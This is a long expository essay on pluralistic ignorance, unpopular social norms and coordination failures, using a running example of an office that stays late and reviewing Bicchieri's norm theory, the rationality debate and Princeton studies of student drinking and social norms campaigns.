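# Group behavior that no member wants: pluralistic ignorance, the Abilene paradox and the enforcement of unpopular norms

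## How a group can do what its members do not want

Groups sometimes continue a practice that most or all of their members would privately prefer to drop, or make a decision that most of them privately oppose. Social psychologists began studying this about a century ago, and sociologists, economists and philosophers have since added their own accounts. The accounts differ mainly on what members know about one another and what happens to a member who stops going along with the group.

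The thirty people in an office might all stay until eight every day, even though they usually finish their work by six and each of them would rather the whole office went home then. Their contracts don't require them to stay, and the manager has never asked them to. But anyone who left at six would have to walk past twenty-nine colleagues still at their desks, and would expect it to come up at the next review.

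### What "nobody wants this" means

Maria, one of the workers, prefers to stay tonight, given that the others stay until eight. This is her conditional preference, which is what a person prefers to do given what the others do and expect. If she could set everyone's leaving time at once, including her own, she would choose six o'clock. This is her outcome preference, the pattern of behavior she would choose for the whole group. The two preferences do not contradict each other.

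The word "want" can refer to either kind of preference, which causes a good deal of confusion. In *Diagnosing Norms*, the opening chapter of *Norms in the Wild*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2017) ties preference to choice rather than to liking. Someone who loves chocolate ice cream but is allergic to it will choose vanilla, and in that sense prefers vanilla. Likewise, a family that would like it better to send a young daughter to school and wait may still prefer to marry her off, because the people who matter to them do the same, approve of it and might punish a family that did otherwise. By this usage, Maria and her twenty-nine colleagues all prefer to stay until eight. "Nobody wants this" is therefore false of their conditional preferences but true of their outcome preferences, since each of them would rather everyone left at six.

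An observer who sees only what people choose will miss the second kind of preference. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on TikTok and Instagram with college students, who had real incentives to answer truthfully. On the standard measure, which takes everybody else's use as given, the platforms made the students better off. The estimate turned negative once the researchers counted the harm a platform does to people who stay off it. A later summary of the research, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American students in which users were willing to pay to have the platforms deactivated across their campus for four weeks. The experiment covered only students and a short period, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that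 heavy use shows what users want for their campus.

A third notion, private preference, is what a person would choose if nobody else could see or react to the choice. In the office it matches the outcome preference, since Maria would slip out at six if nobody could notice. The two can also differ. Someone in a shared flat may want everyone in the household to wash up, but would still leave their own pans in the sink if nobody could tell whose they were.

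### Beliefs about what other people believe

Maria's preference for staying depends on two expectations. Her colleagues were at their desks at seven yesterday, so she expects them to be there again. She also believes they think people ought to stay. This is a second-order belief, a belief about what other people believe or prefer.

Bicchieri uses these two parts to define a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow because they believe that most others follow it and think it should be followed. She calls these others the reference network, meaning the people whose conduct and opinions matter to the choice. Maria's reference network is probably her manager and the rest of the floor, not her friends at other firms.

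Bicchieri gave a fuller version in *The Rules We Live By* (2006), the first chapter of her earlier book *The Grammar of Society*. A rule R is a social norm in a population P, for situations of type S, if a large enough part of P meets two conditions:

- Each person knows that R exists and that it applies to situations of type S.
- Each person prefers to conform to R in those situations, provided that (a) she believes that enough of P conforms, and (b) she believes that enough of P expects her to conform. For some people (b) has to be stronger: the others must also prefer that she conform, and be ready to reward or punish her.

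The population follows the norm when enough of these people believe the provisos hold. The 2006 version also limits S to situations where interests conflict but a joint gain is possible. The shorter 2017 definition has no such limit, so it can cover practices like child marriage that do not protect the public from anything.

Neither version requires anybody to like the rule. The conditions concern what each person believes about the others, and those beliefs can be wrong. Bicchieri gives the example of a community where many women dislike wearing a veil, but each believes that enough other people consider it her duty. All of them may then wear it. A norm that most of its followers privately oppose is called an unpopular norm.

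The same behavior may also not be a social norm. If the thirty workers stay because the trains are unbearable before eight, each would stay whatever the others did, and Bicchieri would call the pattern a custom. If they stay only because the others do, and nobody thinks anyone ought to, she would call it a descriptive norm. A rough test is to ask people what they would do if most of their colleagues began to leave at six. Bicchieri considers this less precise than an experiment that changes people's expectations and records what they then do.

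Suppose the personnel department surveys the office and emails each worker separately to say that all thirty would rather leave at six. If everyone reads the email, everyone knows. But Maria cannot tell whether the others have read it or, if they have, whether they think that she has. If instead the manager reads the figure aloud with the whole office in the room, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The difference matters because Maria and her colleagues will each leave only if they expect others to leave.

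### Two situations that look the same at seven o'clock

Game theory can describe why a pattern like this holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) defines a Nash equilibrium as a combination of strategies in which each person's strategy is a best reply to the others'. Nobody can do better by changing strategy alone, but the definition doesn't require the result to be good for anybody.

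In a two-person version of the office, Maria has one colleague, Tom. Each cell below lists Maria's payoff first and Tom's second. The payoffs cover everything they care about, including free evenings and their standing at work.

**A coordination game**

| | Tom leaves at six | Tom stays until eight |
|---|---|---|
| **Maria leaves at six** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **Maria stays until eight** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

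Staying is worth 1 whatever the other does, because it uses up the evening but protects one's reputation. Leaving is worth 3 if the other leaves too and 0 if the other stays. This game has two Nash equilibria, one where both leave and one where both stay. Neither person gains by switching alone, since that lowers their payoff from 3 to 1 in the first equilibrium and from 1 to 0 in the second. Both prefer the first equilibrium, but they can remain in the second for years.

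If Maria thinks Tom will leave with probability p, leaving is worth 3p to her on average and staying is worth 1, so she should leave if p is above one third. In an office of thirty, she may need most of the others to leave before her absence stops standing out, and she can be fairly sure that any one colleague will leave without being sure that most will.

Maria and Tom can get out of the bad equilibrium just by moving together, each expecting the other to move. Nobody has to pay them or watch them afterwards. Switching the side of the road people drive on works the same way, although neither side need be better than the other. On September 3, 1967, the Swedish government switched traffic from the left to the right. Bicchieri suggests that the change went smoothly because nobody wanted to keep to the left once they expected everyone else to drive on the right.

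If the worker who stays while the other leaves gets noticed and promoted, staying alone is worth 4 instead of 1, while the other payoffs stay the same.

**A prisoner's dilemma**

| | Tom leaves at six | Tom stays until eight |
|---|---|---|
| **Maria leaves at six** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Maria stays until eight** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Bicchieri uses these payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma in *The Rules We Live By*. If Tom leaves, Maria gets 4 by staying and 3 by leaving. If Tom stays, she gets 1 by staying and 0 by leaving. Staying is better for her either way, and the same is true for Tom, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to stay. An agreement to leave at six will not last. Both may keep it on the first evening, but each then sees that they would do better by staying, and before long both are working until eight again.

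In this second game, Maria and Tom each prefer both leaving to both staying. This is enough to say that neither wants the pattern they are in, even though Maria would most like to stay while Tom goes home.

Escaping the dilemma requires changing the incentives. If the manager stops counting evening hours toward promotion, and the payoff for staying alone drops from 4 to below 3, the game becomes a coordination game. Both leaving and both staying are then equilibria, so Maria and Tom still have to make the move together. Bicchieri's example of such a dilemma is building latrines in a village where people defecate in the open. Everyone would gain from a collective change, but each person finds the old habit more convenient, and even a few who keep to it can spoil the benefit for the rest. She concludes that the villagers need both a shared change of mind and sanctions to keep up the new practice.

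A social norm can itself change the incentives. Bicchieri argues in *The Grammar of Society* that norms turn games like the prisoner's dilemma into coordination games if each person expects enough others to comply. If Maria expects Tom to go home at six and believes he thinks she should too, she may no longer care to outshine him by staying. But a norm of staying late lowers the payoff for being the only one to leave, which makes the bad equilibrium harder to escape.

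The two games look the same to a visitor at seven o'clock. In both, two people are at their desks, and each would say, if they felt free to, that they would rather both of them were at home.

### Three explanations of the office

The workers may misjudge one another. Each sees twenty-nine people at their desks in the evening and concludes that they are content, or at least that they think a serious employee stays. Her own presence gives them the same impression. Social psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group misjudge, in the same direction, what the others privately think. Miller's (2023) review, *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, includes examples from working life, such as men who hold back from flexible hours and paternity leave although they have personally become more comfortable with both.

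The workers may also read one another correctly. Everyone knows that everyone would rather go home, and they may even joke about it at lunch. They stay because the first to leave would suffer for it, and nobody can count on the others to follow. This is a coordination failure, since all would gain by leaving together but nobody gains by leaving alone. Some of the workers may even tell the manager that they like the long evenings. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means stating in public a preference that one does not hold in private.

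Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, argue that researchers have given too little attention to the difference between pluralistic ignorance and preference falsification. In their account, pluralistic ignorance involves a false belief about other people, while a person who falsifies a preference expects, perhaps correctly, to be penalized for honesty. They apply the term pluralistic ignorance mainly to mistakes about what others do, whereas Miller also applies it to mistakes about attitudes and feelings. The two conditions can occur together. In the cases Kuran made famous, such as the collapse of Communist rule in Eastern Europe, people feared sanctions and also underestimated how many others were hiding the same opinion.

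The penalty for leaving first may come from the other workers, who criticize whoever goes. Tom would love to be at home, but when Maria puts on her coat, he asks whether she is taking a half day. Pressing others to follow a norm that one privately opposes is called false enforcement. It can keep a group working late even if no boss cares about the hours.

These explanations predict different findings. An investigator could ask each worker in confidence how many of the other twenty-nine would rather leave at six. If the workers misjudge one another, their answers will be far too low. If they judge correctly but fear the consequences of going first, the answers will be about right even though the office is still full at seven. To detect false enforcement, the investigator would have to find out who makes the remarks and what those people say in private. More than one explanation may hold in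 the same office, since a colleague's remark about half days can also lead Maria to misjudge what he thinks.

An office where no one wants the late evenings is an extreme case. In most documented cases, only a majority privately objects to what the group does. Miller describes an early survey, published by the psychologists Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport in 1931, in which most white fraternity members at an American university consistently voted to exclude racial minorities but said privately that they had no personal objection to admitting them. Those who favored admission wrongly believed they were the minority, though other members did object. Real offices are probably similar, and perhaps three of the thirty like the quiet after six or have little to go home to. If everyone else starts leaving at six, those three lose something, and the change no longer benefits every member.

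## Pluralistic ignorance: misjudging what the others think

The fraternity survey of 1931 gave pluralistic ignorance its name, but Floyd Allport had described the idea seven years earlier. His textbook *Social Psychology* discussed an "illusion of universality of opinions", the tendency to believe that everyone in a group holds the same opinion. According to *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, Allport thought the illusion arose because people need to know what their peers usually feel and do, but have to infer it from limited and possibly misleading information.

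In 1932, Richard Schanck, another of Allport's students, described a similar pattern in a small, isolated village with a strong Methodist presence, which he called Elm Hollow. Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance* mentions card-playing and dancing among the things the village church banned. On some matters, villagers condemned in public what they accepted in private, and they tended to think their neighbors were stricter than they were. Schanck attributed this partly to one devout, outspoken resident. The fraternity survey had shown that members misjudged one another, and Schanck's study suggested that such a mistake may come partly from one forceful person, though a single village can't show how often that happens.

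Psychologists then largely dropped the subject. Miller's review counts thirteen entries in the main psychology database for the five decades after Allport coined the term, fewer than for 2022 alone. Sociologists and opinion researchers continued to use the idea, mostly for large groups, and Robert Merton wrote in 1968 that pluralistic ignorance was common where members can observe little of one another. When psychologists returned to it in the 1970s, they applied it to people who could easily observe one another, such as witnesses to an accident or members of a committee affected by what Irving Janis called groupthink.

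### Five definitions and one office

Partly because of this split history, researchers do not agree on what pluralistic ignorance is. At least five definitions are in use:

- The psychologists Krech and Crutchfield (1948) described a situation where "no one believes, but everyone believes that everyone else believes". Miller's review credits the formula to an earlier work by Katz and Schanck.
- Miller and McFarland (1991), in *When Social Comparison Goes Awry*, require identical public behavior. A person acts just as the others do, but believes that they feel differently about it.
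- Halbesleben and Buckley (2004), in *Pluralistic ignorance*, call it an error of social comparison, where an individual holds an opinion and wrongly believes that others hold the opposite one.
- Bjerring, Hansen and Pedersen (2014), in *On the rationality of pluralistic ignorance*, set four conditions. Everyone privately believes some proposition P; everyone believes that all the others believe the opposite; everyone acts as if they believed the opposite too; and everyone takes the others' actions as strong evidence of what they privately believe.
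- Sargent and Newman (2021), in *Pluralistic Ignorance Research In Psychology*, ask only that the members of a group wrongly think that other people's thoughts or behavior differ systematically from their own.

Small changes to the office show where these definitions part ways.

| Version of the office | Krech and Crutchfield | Miller and McFarland | Halbesleben and Buckley | Bjerring and colleagues | Sargent and Newman |
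|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All thirty stay and would rather leave; each thinks the rest are content | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, except that three really do like the evenings | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Only Maria, who is new, misjudges the others | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Thirty recruits who have never met; each dislikes long hours and expects the rest to like them | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
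| All work from home; three boast of late nights; the rest stop at six and think they are alone in it | no | no | yes | no | yes |

Read literally, the two strictest definitions would exclude even the fraternity case that gave the concept its name, because some members did object to admitting minorities. Bjerring and colleagues want a clean case for logicians to work with, and requiring unanimity is harmless for that purpose, but it is too strict for describing real groups.

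They have a better reason for leaving out the recruits. In their example, fifty freshmen arrive at a dormitory, find a pile of party invitations in their rooms, and each conclude that the other forty-nine enjoy drinking. All fifty are wrong, but nobody has pretended anything or watched anybody else, and each relied on sensible background information. Sargent and Newman's definition includes such cases, which makes it convenient for survey research. But researchers can then use a survey to establish pluralistic ignorance without showing that anyone acts against their own wishes.

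There is a different disagreement about the home workers in the last row. Miller and McFarland held in 1991 that people are pluralistically ignorant when they misread others who act as they do, and that generalizing from a few unusual people is another kind of error. Miller's 2023 review counts both as pluralistic ignorance. In the micro variant, members see one another well but the behavior they see is misleading, as in the original office. In the macro variant, they see only an unrepresentative part of the group, as with the three boasters. He considers these different phenomena that need different explanations, and thinks that psychologists and sociologists have wrongly treated their accounts as rivals.

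### How members come to misjudge one another

Miller and McFarland's standard example is a classroom. A professor pauses in a difficult lecture and asks for questions. Most of the students are lost, but each keeps a straight face and glances around to see how the others are doing. To avoid embarrassment, no one raises a hand. Each student then concludes from the silence that everyone else has followed the lecture, even though she knows that her own silence hides confusion.

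The two psychologists had looked for the reason in experiments published in 1987. They proposed that people think fear of embarrassment is enough to explain their own silence but not anyone else's. In one experiment, participants rated themselves as more bashful, hesitant and self-conscious than the average person. In another study, which was more like a classroom, participants had a confusing assignment and could go to the experimenter for clarification. According to Miller's review, confused participants who admitted that embarrassment had kept them from going thought that the others had stayed away because they were not confused.

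Miller and McFarland explain this by what people can observe. Maria feels her own worry about leaving at six, but Tom's worry, if he has any, shows few outward signs, so she has much more evidence of her own worry than of his. Later research found the same pattern between groups of students. Black and White students both said they would like more contact with each other, but each group attributed its own reserve to fear of rejection and the other group's to lack of interest.

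These experiments support the first step of the explanation well, because participants explained the same act in two different ways. The experiments are weaker evidence of how long the mistake lasts, since participants faced a single occasion with little at stake, while Maria and Tom have had months of lunches together to discover it.

A member can also misjudge the others without thinking about their motives. Maria knows how she feels and how her colleagues look, but she cannot see her own face. People generally overestimate how much of their inner state shows, which psychologists call the illusion of transparency. For example, they overestimate how easily others can detect their anxiety, their lies and their hidden disgust at a foul drink. Maria may therefore believe that everybody can see her impatience. Her colleagues look calmer than she thinks she does, so she concludes that they mind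 the evenings less, and they conclude the same about her.

Hinting tends to make things worse. Someone who wants to object without causing a scene sends a weak signal and thinks it is stronger than it is. If Tom sighs at half past six, he may feel he has made his position known. Miller cites a finding that managers overestimate how clearly they have delivered criticism, but not how clearly they have delivered praise.

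In a larger group, members have to judge the whole from the people they notice, who are often unusual. Studies of prisons found that both guards and inmates underestimated how many of their peers shared their sympathy for the other side. In one of these studies, from 1982, the guards and prisoners with the harshest views were also the most likely to call themselves spokesmen for their group. People can also overestimate how liberal their peers are. A 1972 study at Vassar College, which had a liberal reputation, found that students did so because the most liberal students and teachers talked the most. An unrepresentative sample misleads only people who don't notice that it is unrepresentative or don't correct for it enough, so the error is partly psychological.

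Members can also give each other a false impression of how the group behaves by choosing whom they confide in. Kitts (2003), in *Egocentric Bias or Information Management*, studied five vegetarian housing cooperatives where members hid behavior that broke the norms and told only people they trusted. Suppose Ana eats a hamburger in town every Friday and tells only her friend Ben. The other residents see her eating lentils at the common table. If everyone with something to hide does the same, each resident will know about a few lapses among close friends and none elsewhere.

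As expected, Kitts found that members' estimates of support for the norms depended on their social ties and were generally too high. His data did not support the rival explanation that people project their own preferences onto the group. He also traced some of the error to one conspicuous resident, the house's "vegan fascist". Kitts studied only five cooperatives with an explicit rule about food, and projection may matter more elsewhere. But his results show that members can misjudge a group even when they interpret what they see sensibly, because other people choose what to reveal to them.

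The different sources of error can reinforce one another. The German opinion researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a "spiral of silence", in which a loud minority passes for the majority and the real majority then falls silent or plays along. Meeting more people can correct a biased sample, but it no longer helps once most of them are playing along. How quickly such misperceptions fade may also depend on how strict a society's norms are. *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that it does, and that this helps to explain why change comes faster in some societies than in others.

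Pluralistic ignorance can also end in a less welcome way, with members gradually adopting the opinion they wrongly attributed to each other. Maria might come to like the evenings because she thinks everyone else does. If all thirty did the same, nobody would be mistaken any longer, and in a survey they would all truthfully say they liked the evenings. Miller points out that researchers would tend to miss such cases, since the misperception would be gone before anyone measured it.

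### False consensus, cascades and bystanders

Pluralistic ignorance can occur together with the false consensus effect, people's tendency to think that others resemble them more than they do, even though the two look like opposites. Pluralistic ignorance concerns the group's average guess about its members' views, while false consensus concerns the correlation between each person's guess and their own view. Suppose that twenty-seven of the thirty workers want to leave at six and three want to stay. Each of the twenty-seven guesses that ten want to leave, and each of the three guesses four. The average guess is 9.4, far below the actual twenty-seven, which is pluralistic ignorance. The guesses also show false consensus, because the workers who want to leave guess a higher number than those who want to stay.

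Geiger and colleagues describe an Australian study of beliefs about climate change. Participants thought that only a minority of Australians believed climate change was natural and that only a minority believed humans caused it, although each view had majority or near-majority support. They also greatly overestimated how many people denied that the climate was changing, and skeptics overestimated this number the most.

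In an information cascade, an idea that three economists introduced in 1992, people who are unsure about a fact decide one after another. For example, a new employee doubts whether working late helps anyone's career. She sees that the twenty people hired before her all stay late, assumes that some of them had good reasons, and sets her doubt aside. The next recruit sees twenty-one people staying. All of them may be wrong about promotion, and very few may have had any evidence, but nobody is acting against their own judgment, because each has come to think that staying is sensible. Maria, by contrast, has kept her own opinion and is mistaken about what her colleagues want.

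The bystander effect is the finding that a person is less likely to help in an emergency when other witnesses are present. Pluralistic ignorance is one possible cause. Bibb Latané and John Darley, who studied the effect around 1970, observed that no member of a crowd wants to be the first to panic over nothing. Each witness stays outwardly calm while working out what is going on, sees that the others look calm, and concludes that they have found no cause for alarm. Unlike the office example, this does not require an established practice that anyone dislikes, and the whole episode may last only a minute.

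Other causes could produce the same inaction. *Pluralistic ignorance in the bystander effect* (Rendsvig, 2014) compares some of them using formal models. In one model, witnesses help whenever they believe there has been an accident. In another they are apathetic city dwellers, and in a third they hesitate and look to others when in doubt. Only the third model fits the experiments reasonably well, and in it a group can end in pluralistic ignorance with nobody helping. This makes misreading others a good explanation of the experiments, although the fit does not show what the participants were thinking.

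### Do the people involved reason badly?

Maria concludes from the full office that everyone except her is happy to stay. Yet she is staying against her wishes, which is an obvious reason to think the others might be too.

Bjerring and colleagues accept that a rational person would have this thought, but argue that she may still reasonably dismiss it. They say it is sensible for her to act against her private opinion if standing out would be worse for her than going along. They also think Maria's belief is reasonable, because in ordinary situations her observation of twenty-nine colleagues outweighs her knowledge of her own case. They make an exception for Andersen's tale of the emperor's new clothes, where everyone can plainly see that the emperor is naked and should suspect that the admiring crowd is pretending. Their claim requires only one possible case where nobody is irrational.

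Grosz (2018), in *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance*, replies that these two kinds of evidence should not be weighed against each other. If one colleague tells you that it is raining and another tells you that it isn't, you weigh their statements. But suppose you see a table in a shop that looks red, and a clerk then tells you that a red light is shining on it. Her statement makes your observation worthless as evidence of the table's color, without giving you any evidence that the table is some other color. Philosophers call this kind of evidence an undercutting defeater.

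Grosz's clearest case is a dictator with thirty advisers. Some of their predecessors died for disagreeing with him. He proposes a policy, and all thirty praise it. An adviser who privately thinks the policy unsound knows that any colleague who shared her view would praise it too. Their praise is therefore no evidence of what they think, and she is not justified in believing that it is sincere.

The classroom is a harder case for Grosz, because a confused student can't be sure that her classmates would stay silent if they were confused. Some might accept a little embarrassment to learn. Grosz compares her to a customer who reads on a table's price tag that the shop sometimes changes its lighting. The customer can't rule out that the table's color is misleading, so she should suspend judgment.

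Miller and McFarland's findings suggest a defense of the student. If she believes that she is more easily embarrassed than other people, she can infer little about why they are silent from why she is. Grosz doubts that she is entitled to this belief, because her own fear of embarrassment is no evidence that others are less afraid. She would be entitled to it if, say, her therapist had told her that she was unusually fearful. Grosz accepts that such a student could be both mistaken and reasonable, but thinks that the cases in the literature are rarely like this.

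A small calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose Maria initially thinks Tom is equally likely to want to stay or to want to leave. If he wants to stay, he will certainly be at his desk at seven. If he would rather leave, the pressure to stay will still keep him there with probability s. By Bayes' rule, once she sees him at his desk, the probability that he wants to be there is 1/(1 + s). This is 0.83 if s is 0.2, so she has learned a good deal, but only 0.51 if s is 0.95, so she has learned almost nothing. For the dictator's advisers, s is close to 1. Miller and McFarland's participants behaved as if s were high for themselves and low for everyone else.

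By this reasoning, Grosz has the stronger argument about the office. Everyone there faces the same review and walks past the same desks, so Maria has no good reason to assume that Tom would feel free to leave. Seeing twenty-nine colleagues instead of one does not support her conclusion, since she would expect a full office either way. At a student party, where people may know little about how much the others fear looking dull, Bjerring and colleagues are right that behavior carries some information. Whether that is enough to justify a belief depends on how sure a person has to be before believing something, which neither side settles.

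Both sides also assume that Maria knows she is pretending. Philip Sink's talk *A Logical Model of Pluralistic Ignorance* (2022) argues that the case for irrationality depends on assumptions like this about self-knowledge. The illusion of transparency may be a real example of how this assumption can fail. If Maria mistakenly thinks that her impatience shows on her face, she doesn't see herself as pretending, so her own behavior gives her no reason to suspect that others are.

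Better reasoning might change little in practice. Bjerring and colleagues doubt that warning people they may be misjudging one another is enough, since a rational person has already considered that possibility and needs evidence about her actual group. Hansen, one of the three, showed in a separate logical analysis that pluralistic ignorance can survive even when some members announce what they really believe. If Maria followed Grosz's advice, she would stop believing that her colleagues like the evenings and admit that she doesn't know what they want. Grosz would then no longer call her pluralistically ignorant, but Maria would probably still stay until eight, because she would have no more reason than before to expect anyone to follow her out.

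## Student drinking: the case studied most

Psychologists have studied pluralistic ignorance in college drinking more than in any other practice. Students could report both how much they drank and what they thought of it, and universities wanted to reduce the drinking. If students drink partly because each overestimates how much the others like it, a university could reduce drinking by telling students what their peers actually think. Many universities have tried this, so drinking is one of the few practices for which there is evidence on how trying to correct the misperception behind a practice affects it.

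### The Princeton studies

In 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published four studies of students at Princeton University, where alcohol was central to social life. In a Princeton psychology thesis, *The Effects of the Outdoor Action Frosh Trip on Freshmen's Adaptation*, Wardwell (1999) writes that most older students belonged to eating clubs, whose tap rooms gave out free alcohol from Thursday to Saturday. Drinking also had less pleasant consequences for students, such as having to look after a drunk roommate.

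In the first study, students from all four years rated how comfortable they felt with the drinking habits of Princeton students, and how comfortable they thought the average undergraduate felt. They rated themselves much less comfortable than the average student. They also overestimated how uniform their peers' support for the drinking was.

If students report their own comfort accurately and guess the average accurately, the mean of the guesses equals the mean of the self-ratings. A gap means that students overrated their peers' comfort, understated their own, or both. The two ratings alone don't show which.

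The second study addressed two weaknesses in the first. In the first study, every student answered the question about themselves first, and "the average student" was too vague to rate easily. In the second, half the students answered about others first, and the questions covered their friends. The gap remained. Students presumably know their friends fairly well, so guessing about strangers can't explain all of it.

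Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, asked newly arrived Princeton students almost the same two questions, using a scale from 1 (not at all comfortable) to 11 (very comfortable). On average, the students rated their own comfort at 6.98 and the average student's at 7.76, a gap of about 0.8 points. Their average self-rating was above the midpoint of 6, which hardly suggests a practice that nobody wants. However, these students were new to the campus and may have differed from those in the 1993 studies.

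The question also doesn't directly measure what students want. A student who spent last Saturday looking after a friend who was sick from drinking may be uncomfortable with campus drinking and still look forward to next Saturday. To learn her outcome preference, a researcher would have to ask how much she would like everyone on campus to drink, herself included. To learn her private preference, the researcher would have to ask how much she would drink if nobody noticed.

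The third study followed second-year students through one semester. Prentice and Miller chose them because they already knew the campus norms but had not yet settled into their own drinking habits. The students answered questions about their comfort with student drinking and how much they drank in September, and again about eight weeks later. Over that time, the men's attitudes moved toward the position they wrongly attributed to the average student, while the women's did not.

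The study had no comparison group, so something else, such as eight more weeks of parties, could have caused the men's change. The women showed no such change over the same semester, which counts against a simple effect of time, although men and women may have spent the semester differently. Wardwell adds that the men's behavior also changed and that the women became more alienated. Schroeder and Prentice mention only the men's attitudes, and they attribute the alienation finding to a separate study, where it appeared in both sexes.

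The conformity did not reappear when Schroeder and Prentice followed first-year students on the same campus. The men's own comfort barely changed, from 7.15 to 7.05, while their estimate of the average student's comfort fell from 7.87 to 7.12. The gap closed again, but this time because the men corrected their view of their peers. Schroeder and Prentice suggest that new students were less sure of their first guesses, or that years of alcohol education at Princeton had begun to change opinion. Either way, one semester's result from 1993 is weak evidence that people generally come to like what they think everyone else likes.

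The fourth study used a ban on beer kegs that Princeton had recently introduced. Students thought that the average student disliked the ban more than they did. Prentice and Miller asked students how many signatures they would collect against it and how many hours they would spend discussing a protest. To measure attachment to the university, they also asked how many class reunions students expected to attend and how likely they were to donate. Those who felt out of step with their peers were less willing to protest and seemed less attached to Princeton.

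These are correlations, and the link with attachment could run either way, since a student who already feels like an outsider may assume that her opinions are unusual. Students also reported only whether they intended to protest, not whether they did. But the study does extend the argument beyond drinking, because a mistaken sense of being alone may keep people from speaking up about a rule as well as from leaving a party. Wardwell calls the ban unpopular, which complicates the claim that students would privately prefer less drinking, though they could dislike losing kegs and still want fewer drunken evenings.

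### Telling students about the misperception

The idea of correcting students' beliefs came from an earlier survey. In 1986, Wesley Perkins and Alan Berkowitz asked students which of five statements best matched their own attitude to drinking, and which best matched the general attitude on campus. For themselves, almost two thirds chose a moderate statement that accepted getting drunk occasionally if it did not interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20 percent chose one of the two more permissive statements for themselves, but more than 60 percent chose one of them for the campus.

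Most alcohol programs at the time explained the law and the effects of alcohol, or taught students to make responsible decisions. According to Perkins and Berkowitz's figures, most students already held the moderate opinions these programs tried to instill, but they did not know that their peers shared them.

Schroeder and Prentice tested whether giving students that knowledge would change how much they drank. During the first week of classes, 452 first-year students, about half of those eligible, attended a session with their residential group. The researchers assigned each group of 12 to 20 students to one of two versions of the session. In both, the students watched a seven-minute video of drinking scenes and then had a twenty-minute discussion led by an older student.

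In the peer-oriented version, the leader described the earlier findings at Princeton and asked why students might misjudge one another and how this affected social life. In the individual-oriented version, the group discussed how a person makes responsible decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, 143 of the students completed a questionnaire that did not mention the sessions. The researchers had to stop collecting answers early because the student newspaper published an article about the project.

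| Average drinks per week | Peer-oriented discussion | Individual-oriented discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 2.29 | 4.02 |
| Men | 3.81 | 5.81 |
| All students | 3.10 | 5.05 |

About a fifth of each group did not drink at all, so the difference came from how much the drinkers drank. Almost two drinks fewer a week, about a third of a standard deviation, is a large effect for one short discussion, but the estimate is very uncertain. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = .05), and a rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95 percent confidence interval from nearly zero to almost four drinks fewer a week. Even that interval is too narrow, because the analysis treats the 143 students as independent cases even though people who live together often drink together.

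The study also had no group without a discussion, because university officials thought it wrong to offer some students a potentially useful session and others nothing. It is therefore possible that the individual-oriented discussion increased drinking, although it seems more likely that the other discussion reduced it. Schroeder and Prentice acknowledge a related possibility, that talking about personal decisions made students in the individual-oriented discussion more concerned about drinking.

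Students' estimate of the average student's comfort with drinking fell from 7.76 in September to 7.31 at the follow-up. Surprisingly, it fell in both versions of the discussion, with no sign of a difference between them. The peer-oriented discussion apparently changed students' drinking without correcting this belief any more than the other discussion did.

Schroeder and Prentice explain this by distinguishing what a norm prescribes from how much pressure people feel to follow it. All the students had completed a questionnaire on how much they feared other people's disapproval. After the individual-oriented discussion, the more fearful students drank more than average, regardless of how comfortable with drinking they thought their peers were. The less fearful students drank less when they thought others were more comfortable with drinking than they were. After the peer-oriented discussion,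 both groups showed the pattern previously seen only in the less fearful students. Schroeder and Prentice conclude that the peer-oriented discussion had weakened the pressure to drink.

They offer two guesses about how the pressure weakened. The students may have learned early enough to discount how cheerful others looked at their first parties. Or they may have learned that opinions on campus varied widely, so that someone who disliked the drinking no longer felt like an outlier, even if her estimate of the average opinion had not changed. The second guess fits the illusion of universality that Allport described, but the follow-up did not ask students how much they thought opinions varied. The statistical evidence for the weaker pressure is about as fragile as the main result, since it depends on a three-way interaction in the same 143 students.

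### Campaigns about how much others drink

Alcohol-related deaths at several American universities had by then made student drinking urgent for administrators. The Daily Princetonian's *A history lesson* (2007) reports that Princeton's trustees launched an initiative on alcohol abuse because they feared a similar death on their campus. The newspaper describes pluralistic ignorance as a mistake about how much other students drink. Schroeder and Prentice had instead studied a mistake about how other students feel about drinking, and had explicitly set aside the question of amounts.

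Students misjudge both how much their peers drink and how their peers feel about drinking, so the two errors are easy to confuse. *Young people's overestimation of peer substance use* traces the finding on amounts to 1963, when Bruun and Hauge reported that young Nordic men tended to think their contemporaries drank more than they did. In a later nationwide American survey, 71 percent of students overestimated their peers' drinking. In another study, participants estimated that their peers drank about twice as much as they reported drinking themselves.

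The amount students drink is also easier to put on a poster. In social norms marketing, a university surveys its students and publicizes the result, for example that most of them have four drinks or fewer at a party. Perkins (2002), in *Social Norms and the Prevention of Alcohol Misuse in Collegiate Contexts*, reviews the case for working on norms and finds that parents' norms have only a modest influence once students are at college. This is a good reason for campaigns to focus on what other students do.

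The early support for these campaigns was mostly correlational. *Misperceiving the College Drinking Norm and Related Problems* (Perkins, Haines and Rice, 2005) examined how misperceptions and exposure to alcohol information related to heavy drinking across the country. According to *Survey* (Park, 2005), an article in Georgetown University's student newspaper, the study covered more than 76,000 students at 130 colleges and found that students' beliefs about their peers' drinking were a major indicator of how much they drank themselves. But heavy drinkers may overestimate other people's drinking because they spend their evenings with heavy drinkers, or because they like to think that everyone does it. Either explanation would produce the same correlation in a sample of any size.

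The first large evaluation of the campaigns, *Perception and Reality* (Wechsler et al., 2003), compared 37 colleges that had social norms programs with 61 that had none, using national surveys from 1997, 1999 and 2001. Drinking did not fall on any of seven measures at the colleges with programs, and it rose on two. However, the colleges chose whether to run a program, and those where drinking was getting worse may have been more likely to start one.

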